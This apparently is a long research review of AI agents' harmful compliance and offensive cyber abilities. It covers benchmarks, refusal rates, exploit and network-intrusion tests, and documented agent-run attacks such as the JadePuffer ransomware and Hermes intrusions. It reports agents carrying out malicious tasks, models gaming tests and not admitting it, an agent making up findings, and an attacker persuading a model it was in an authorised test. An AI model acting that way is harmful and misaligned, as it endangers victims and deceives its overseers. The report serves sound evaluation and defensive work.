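| Mistral Large 2 | 80.8% | 1.9% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 23.1% |
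| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90% is therefore 47 of 52 tasks, not 90% of all 104. As an agent, it completed only 17.3% of the requests for harmful content.

Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models are riskier as agents, but the shell results support this only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three more tasks than its predecessor, while GPT-5 refused almost twice as many as GPT-4o and completed fewer. The screen results are better evidence. Gemini's completion rate more than doubled between versions while its refusals stayed near zero, so the newer model was mainly better at using a screen. Claude 4 Sonnet completed no tasks by screen, but this probably reflects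 the harness more than the model, since the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than half.

OS-Harm, another 2025 test, uses machines like those in OSWorld. According to *OSGuard* (2026), it covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. *OSGuard* also notes that many tasks in such tests make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. Its own test instead gives agents ordinary requests that become dangerous only because of the state of the machine.

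### Harm spread over many steps

A harmful goal can also be hard to see when it is split into ordinary steps. Exporting a customer list, compressing it and uploading it to an outside address are all routine jobs, but together they may amount to theft. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 such cases, covering ten types of harm, for *AgentHazard*. They ran the cases in three harnesses, mostly with open-weight models, and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge from each run's record whether the agent had done harm.

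The paper's abstract gives a rate of 73.6%, for Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code. Other combinations went higher:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

The harness affected the results as much as the model did. Kimi K2 did harm in about a quarter of cases in Claude Code and in nine out of ten in IFlow. Its successor did harm more often in one harness and less often in the other two, so these results show no steady trend with newer models. The judge's verdict does not distinguish between an agent that stopped and one that could not do the work in that harness, so a low rate may reflect either.

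Harm became more common as agents completed more steps. With one Qwen coding model in IFlow, the judge found harm in 23.5% of cases after the first step and 67.6% after the third. A model trained to recognise unsafe requests flagged only 4.1% of the first steps and 27.0% of the cases when it saw all the steps together.

### Current models

The most recent figures for closed models come from their developers. Anthropic (2026) gives its models 61 prohibited requests as coding agents, such as writing malware, and runs each one ten times. It also gives them 112 harmful tasks on a sandboxed computer, including covert surveillance and large-scale abuse of online services. The models run without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. These are the refusal rates it published in October 2026:

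| Model | Harmful coding requests | Harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so it did not improve simply by refusing everything that sounded dangerous. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones.

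Newer models do not always refuse more harmful requests. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the harmful computer tasks, 14 points more than the newer Opus 5.5 did in the October figures. Changes to the test may account for part of that gap, since Mythos 5.1's refusal rate also changed between the two reports, rising from 85.7% to 87.5% on computer tasks and falling from 90.3% to 88.5% on coding requests.

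OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. It mentions fraud and help with planning violence as examples but gives no figures.

Some open-weight models almost never refuse harmful requests. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that AutoGLM-Phone, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and two versions of GUI-Owl refused none of its misuse tasks. The much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of them at the first step.

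### Refusing in conversation, complying in action

Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks so that a single written answer would be enough. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these in conversation, but only 50.0% of similar tasks as an agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rates were 95.5% and 88.6%. Tian and colleagues compared the two roles using identical requests for harmful content:

| Model | Refused as chatbot | Refused as agent |
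|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 82.7% |

One proposed cause is that developers trained models to refuse mainly in conversation, and this training transfers poorly to tool use. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest this, and Anthropic reached a similar view about its own models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making mustard gas. The Decoder reported that the company found kinds of misuse in graphical interfaces that were rare or absent in text, and concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings". The explanation fits the results, but these comparisons did not isolate the effect of training.

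Part of the gap may come from the instructions given with the task. In CUAHarm, the agent's standing instructions told it strongly to finish the task, while the chatbot's were those of an ordinary assistant. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction telling GPT-4o to refuse malicious or illegal requests, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. The differences between harnesses in AgentHazard also suggest that the model's training is only part of the explanation.

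Agents may also carry out harmful requests because they look ordinary. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked for favours from agents they did not own. The agents did most of what they asked, including handing over 124 email records, and refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests this weakness by placing extremist or otherwise prohibited material inside neutral office tasks, such as converting a file to another format.

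*SEAM* (2026) reports that agents also cause harm they know about, so failure to notice the harm cannot be the whole explanation. It tests agents on everyday dangers, such as allergies and drug interactions, that become apparent only when the agent combines two facts that are harmless on their own.

Working as an agent can also make a model more cautious. A chatbot that starts refusing halfway through an answer may already have given the harmful part, whereas an agent can still stop before completing the task. In the phone study, agents refused much more often over a whole run than at the first step. Models often refuse fewer requests as agents than as chatbots, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more.

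### Compliance times success

Two probabilities determine how often an agent completes harmful tasks. Let *C* be the probability that it complies, and *S* the probability that it succeeds once it has complied. The probability *H* of a harmful completion is:

*H* = *C* × *S*

Suppose an agent complies with half of all harmful requests. If it succeeds in 20% of the tasks it attempts, it completes 10% of those requests (*H* = 0.5 × 0.2). If a more capable successor complies just as often but succeeds 90% of the time, *H* rises to 45%. To bring *H* back to 10%, the developer would have to reduce compliance from 50% to about 11% (0.10 / 0.90).

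AgentHarm's results show both factors at work. Its scores include partial credit, so *S* here is the average score on tasks the model did not refuse:

| Model | *C* | *S* | *C* × *S* | Measured harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.2% | 62.7% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 98.9% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 90.1% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.8% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

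GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused, so the 20-point difference between their harm scores comes from ability. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally able, and their harm scores differed because Claude refused far more often. GPT-4o's measured score is slightly above the product because it earned some partial credit on runs that counted as refusals.

The completion rate on harmless twins of the harmful tasks gives another estimate of *S*. In CUAHarm, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of the twins and completed 82.7% of them. Multiplying that rate by the 69.2% of harmful tasks it did not refuse predicts a 57.2% completion rate on harmful tasks, close to the actual 59.6%.

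Anthropic's newer figures cover only *C*. If every run without a refusal counts as compliance, Haiku 4.5 complied with 41.1% of the harmful computer tasks and Haiku 5.5 with 17.4%. Haiku 5.5 would complete more of them only if its success rate on the tasks it attempts were more than about 2.4 times Haiku 4.5's. For example, if Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 40% of its attempts, Haiku 5.5 would have to succeed in about 95% of its own to complete as many.

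The formula applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. At an 11% compliance rate, there is a 44% chance that the agent would comply at least once in five independent attempts. In practice, though, a model may refuse the same request every time.

### Are the tests fair?

Many CUAHarm tasks are also routine administration, so an agent that complies may have treated its user as the machine's owner. The test's harmless versions of the tasks partly answer this objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of them, so its refusals depended on the malicious intent and not just the commands. GPT-5 refused 29 of the 52 tasks, which also suggests that many were recognisably harmful, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one. The objection still applies to tasks that hardly any model refuses. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making their tasks explicitly malicious.

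A simulated machine is also easier to abuse than a defended one. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose simulated tools because they are cheap and safe to run, but acknowledge that these make tasks easier and less realistic, and describe the results as proxies for harm. CUAHarm uses a realistic machine, but the agent already has the administrator password. Tian and colleagues reply that many people grant their agents this access because agents can do little useful work without it. Even so, completing one of these tasks is much easier than breaking into a network that people are defending.

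In other respects the tests may understate the danger, because in both the user makes a single request and never rephrases it or argues with a refusal. With the added text that weakens refusals, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 70.7% to 83.7% when Andriushchenko and colleagues sampled five attempts and kept the highest-scoring one. Tests of a model alone may also overstate the danger, because they leave out the filters and account checks that a commercial service may add.

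Automatic judges make mistakes too. Tian and colleagues used language models to monitor CUAHarm's agents, and the monitors recognised only 77% of the malicious tasks on average. They did worse when shown only the commands, since the same command could copy a folder of photographs for a backup or a theft. AgentHazard's judge has an easier task because it is given the harmful objective in advance. Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the problem by using a model only for narrow questions, such as whether a message was on topic, and by checking runs by hand. Their separate judge of refusals could still be fooled, but its errors do not affect the harm score.

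Feng and colleagues had people review AgentHazard's tasks, but the rates depend on how a model judged each run. For one combination of model and harness, the paper gives 57.8% in its main results and 43.0% in its step-by-step analysis, without explaining the difference. Feng and colleagues also used Qwen3-Coder's runs to decide which tasks to keep, which may have raised that model's score. Rates from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. *SEAM* does not compare its absolute rates with those of other benchmarks, because each one counts different kinds of harm.

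## How well do agents attack computers in controlled tests?

Tests of harmful requests mostly measure whether an agent will comply. To find out whether it could break into well-built software or a company's network, researchers give it real programs or a simulated network to attack, usually with the model's safeguards switched off. The scores therefore measure what a model can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get it to do. In 2026 the best agents completed simulated intrusions that would take an expert about 20 hours, but hardly any of the tests included a defender.

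### Three kinds of test

The shortest tests are puzzles, which security researchers call capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a token, the flag, behind a weakness in a small program or website, and the agent passes if it exploits the weakness and submits the token. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release, solved them in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Recent models solve puzzles so easily that OpenAI no longer uses its own set, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

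Exploit benchmarks give the agent a known flaw in real software, and it must write an exploit that takes control of the program. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control is still difficult for human specialists despite decades of research.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The agent has to complete many steps in sequence, like the phases of an intrusion. The ninth step may need a password found in the third, so the agent has to keep track of what it has learned.

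### Working exploits for known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run its own code on the target and fetch a secret value. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

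These are the numbers of working exploits in May 2026, with two hours per flaw and standard defences switched off:

| Model | Total | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
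| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 14 minutes per flaw, so its low score may be partly due to stopping early.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17.5% of the total, but the benchmark's creators estimated for Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws let an attacker take control. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore uses 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum. Mythos Preview exploited 27% of that maximum and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%.

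The rule that agents must use the intended flaw also lowers the count, although an attacker could use any flaw that worked. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview fetched the secret value on 226 tasks, including 69 on which it took some other route. Switching off the standard defences raised the count. When Wang and colleagues turned them on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

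Failed attempts cost little for an attacker who can afford to try many flaws. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per flaw attempted, or about $260 per working exploit with the failures included.

### Why a fresh set of flaws matters

Scores rose quickly over the summer. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. These figures can't be compared directly with those from May, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and removed the time limit for its own models. The revised version also keeps agents offline, which makes cheating and escape harder. In other ExploitGym runs, described in a later section, OpenAI's agents had compromised an outside company's systems.

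ExploitBench, a smaller benchmark, tests agents on 41 flaws in V8. It keeps many of the normal defences on and gives partial credit for 16 stages on the way to full control. In May, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so on any of them in the same harness. By September, Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, and Sol had scored 78.5%.

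Astra's perfect score may be partly due to what it remembered from training. The flaws, and exploits for some of them, were public before its training data ended. In one case, OpenAI saw Astra fail to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recall a different one from training and use that instead. Old exploits are little help against machines with the relevant updates installed. Newly public flaws are more dangerous because many machines still have them, but a model cannot have learned about them in training.

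OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The results on this and the other benchmarks were:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym, revised version | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, working out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

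Memory explains at most part of the fall from 100% to 39.0%. The original set gives credit for partial progress, while the new one tests for full control and includes complete releases of Chrome among its targets. Some of the new flaws may not allow full control. The new set also has only 20 flaws, so each one is worth five percentage points.

Sol's 5.5% is also too low, because the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%. Astra's lead is therefore still large, but probably closer to threefold than sevenfold. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers.

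Two other tests gave similar results. Astra also had a large lead on SRE-Bench, which uses programs that its creators wrote privately, so no model could have seen them in training. In the spring, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 attacks were reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview reproduced each one within eight attempts and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

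Cheating can inflate scores even when the flaws are new. By July 2026, every model AISI had checked for cheating had tried to take disallowed shortcuts in its tests, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the testers tell the agent which flaw to use. An attacker without that information has to find a flaw, and the evidence is mixed on how much better recent models are at finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence to assess how well models find flaws.

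In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their average for 2025. The increase may be due to the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected companies in April, but it may also be due to the free use Anthropic offered, worth up to $100 million. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws.

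By September there was stronger evidence from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in which the testers had planted no flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unreported flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date phone.

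### Attacking a simulated network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four zones. The agent starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It limited each run to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Runs completed | Average steps completed |
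|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. No model had finished that range before. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests, so a score can become outdated even when the model's name stays the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos 5 was second, and both came close to finishing it on average.

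An agent that succeeds in three out of ten runs can still be useful to an attacker, who can run it repeatedly. If the runs were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier when tested on short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier when tested on The Last Ones. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July, AISI and its US counterpart found that the newer Kimi K3 trailed the leading American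 closed models.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI also measures time horizons for security work, using its short tasks rather than its ranges. Its measure resembles METR's but focuses on 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

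AISI cannot say by how much, because it has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Human experts have attempted only a little over a third of AISI's tasks, so most of the expert completion times are estimates.

The horizon depends heavily on how many tokens an agent may use. AISI's standard limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, which was reasonable when older models got stuck early and AISI saw little benefit from letting them continue. Newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the higher limit, which made the doubling time more than a third shorter.

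The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these failures look like a lack of ability. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could get further than many published scores suggest.

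### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find flaws unknown to the software's maker and write working exploits for them (zero-day exploits), at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

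OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

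The benchmarks contributed to this decision, but the most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. Astra could also use the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

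These results fit the first condition best, though two targets are weak evidence for "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have all their protections in place. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and did not report using a large team of agents. Neither published account identifies the hardened targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were equally difficult. Even if OpenAI interprets "many" too loosely, a model that broke into an up-to-date browser without guidance is close enough to the threshold to justify the stronger precautions.

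### Defenders, alarms and unfamiliar networks

Intrusion is easier in the ranges than in a real company's network. The agent starts inside the network, so it does not have to break in. The testers also build in a chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal, whereas a real network may have no such chain, or the chain may be hidden among thousands of irrelevant machines. AISI's ranges had no security staff to shut off a stolen account, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

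Stealth may be harder to improve than other attack skills. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at long, multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for Sol. On short tasks that tested evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and a real-time response to intruders. By late October, its list of publications included no results from them.

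Most of these tests also measure an agent working alone. According to OpenAI, a person doing ordinary security research usually points the agent at a promising part of the software, suggests ideas and stops it from following dead ends. A skilled attacker could do the same, so an unaided agent's score may understate what an attacker and an agent could achieve together.

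## How much of a real attack have agents run without a person?

Agents have done most of the technical work in several real intrusions since late 2025, sometimes for hours at a time. In the best-documented attacks, a person still chose the target and set up the system that attacked it. In headlines, "fully autonomous" usually refers to the agent's work between those human decisions.

### Degrees of autonomy

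An attacker can hand over more or less of the job. For an attack on a small accountancy firm, the main possibilities are:

| Degree | The person | The model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Carries out the attack | Answers questions, such as what an error message means |
| Single steps | Carries out most of the attack | Does one job, such as sorting stolen files by client |
| Most steps, under direction | Decides what happens next or approves each new phase | Carries out the work in between |
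| Whole intrusion from one goal | Names the firm and what to take from it | Does everything from entry to theft |

A single attack can combine several of these. For example, a person may leave the search for valuable files to an agent but handle the ransom negotiations alone. The answer also depends on whether we measure the agent's share of the work or the person's control over the attack. An agent that runs a thousand commands between two approvals has done nearly all the work, but the person could have stopped the attack at either approval.

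Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, in cases that vary widely in how much the agents did without a person. Some attackers used Claude only as an engineering assistant. A Russian espionage group had it run commands inside victims' networks, while a person made each targeting decision. Other attackers ran teams of agents against several victims at once and left them unattended for hours or days. In one of these operations, agents did nearly all the work and, in about 34 hours, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations.

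Even in the most independent of these operations, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. Anthropic also points out that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches it reports. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, so a victim who was once not worth the labour may become worth attacking.

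Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. In June 2026, Anthropic published a broader study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. The study found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. But it included only accounts with enough detail to assess.

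### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first widely reported attack run largely by agents. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

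The attackers had built software that gave jobs to groups of Claude Code agents. A person entered a target, and the agents surveyed it, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found. A person then read the findings and decided whether to attack. Once inside, the agents collected credentials and worked out what each one opened, and people authorised using the credentials on particularly sensitive systems. The agents also sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, but a person made the final decision about what to take.

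These reviews were short. In one example, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing. In another, the agent worked in a company's database for 2 to 6 hours, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which excludes choosing the victims, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It based these figures on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not say what it counted as a unit of work. If short reviews went with short agent runs, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time in the two examples, so the overall estimate must count something other than time or include other work, such as preparing the operation.

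Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password fails at the next login, but an invented finding from a stolen document could mislead a spy agency for much longer.

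Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The report also names no victims. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups, which makes its newer cases easier to check.

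The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The company is well placed to know what Claude did, because it holds the records of the attackers' requests and the model's replies. It can see much less of what the attackers did by hand or with other tools, and any such work would lower the agents' share. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and argues in the report that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence. None of this makes the campaign itself doubtful.

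### JadePuffer

The strongest claim so far about a criminal attack comes from the security company Sysdig, which recorded an extortion attack in late June 2026 by an unknown actor it named JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, called the attack the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from end to end.

The agent entered a machine connected to the internet, searched it for credentials, and then moved to a separate server that held a company's production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. During the attack, it used only known methods and ran more than 600 distinct payloads, which are pieces of code that an attacker sends to a victim's machine.

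Clark had several reasons to think a model was in control. The payloads contained explanations in plain English, which people rarely bother to write in code they will use once. The agent also responded sensibly to ordinary text on the machine, which an automatic scanner would have ignored. The best evidence is its response when a login it had set up failed. It identified the likely cause and sent a correction 31 seconds later, and the next login succeeded.

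A person could hardly have read the error, understood it and written the correction in 31 seconds. A conventional script could have reacted even faster, but only to a failure its author had foreseen. The timing is therefore good evidence that a model chose that step. It does not show whether somebody was watching or had given the agent a detailed plan beforehand. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration.

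The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) carried a headline that described the attack as having "no human at the keyboard". The phrase resembles one of Clark's own. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), Clark says that the model's decisions drove the attack, "rather than a human at the keyboard". But in the same interview, Clark says that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". That person:

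- chose the victim;
- set up the server that controlled the attack;
- set up another server to receive stolen data;
- apparently supplied the credential for the database server.

The credential matters most, because it gave the agent an administrator's access to its main target. Sysdig did not see the agent find it anywhere on the victim's systems. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier breach, while Clark's written report describes its origin only as unknown. If a person did supply it, the agent broke into the first machine itself but entered the second with a credential it had been given.

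"No human at the keyboard" is fair if it means that nobody typed the commands, but it is wrong as a description of the whole crime, as other security firms said. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who pointed out that a human operator still directed the model and looked clearly unskilled.

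The extortion was also poorly executed. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also works, so Clark could not tell whether the operator had supplied it or the model had reproduced it from its training data. The agent wrote that it had copied the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig could not verify this. According to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), the security company NCC Group thought the attack might have been a proof of concept.

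Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that JadePuffer returned to the same first machine in July and used the same contact address for the ransom. It brought a purpose-built program for encrypting files, including trained AI models and their training data. The program protected its encryption key in a way that would let the attacker restore the files, which corrected the earlier mistake. When the first attempt to deliver the program failed, the agent wrote and revised scripts for a little over five minutes until it found a workaround. NCC Group says the ransomware eventually ran. Clark again found no evidence that data had left the machine.

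The second attack is better evidence that an agent adapted than that it worked alone. Clark does not establish who wrote the new program, but considers it consistent with an operator who puts work into reusable tools between attacks. The first machine may also have been a decoy. Clark mentions text planted for an intruder to find and files captured inside a "jail", and the machine was still open to the same attacker weeks later. An attack on a decoy can show how an agent behaves, but it is weak evidence of what the agent could do against a defended network.

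### Two governments in July 2026

In July, attackers used the same open-source agent, Hermes, against two Asian governments. Nous Research released Hermes in February, and anyone can download it, so the attackers did not need an account with a company that could monitor the agent and shut it off. However, the model behind an open-source agent may still run on a company's servers.

The larger attack hit Taiwan between 1 and 4 July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) describes 12 waves in which agents started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took over more than 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. The attackers combined Hermes with a second open-source agent, OpenClaw, and could run up to eight agents at a time in each wave. The agents chose which systems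 to map and when to move into new sectors, and they got in mainly through weak passwords and badly configured systems. They also checked some of the government's published sample code for flaws, but this produced no confirmed exploits.

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) makes the strongest claim about the case, describing the attack as fully autonomous. Tenable calls it "near-autonomous", a term from Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore. Surace noted that people had selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the software and reportedly persuaded the underlying model that it was taking part in an authorised security test. By that account, an agent came close to running a whole intrusion from one goal, but only after people had done considerable preparation.

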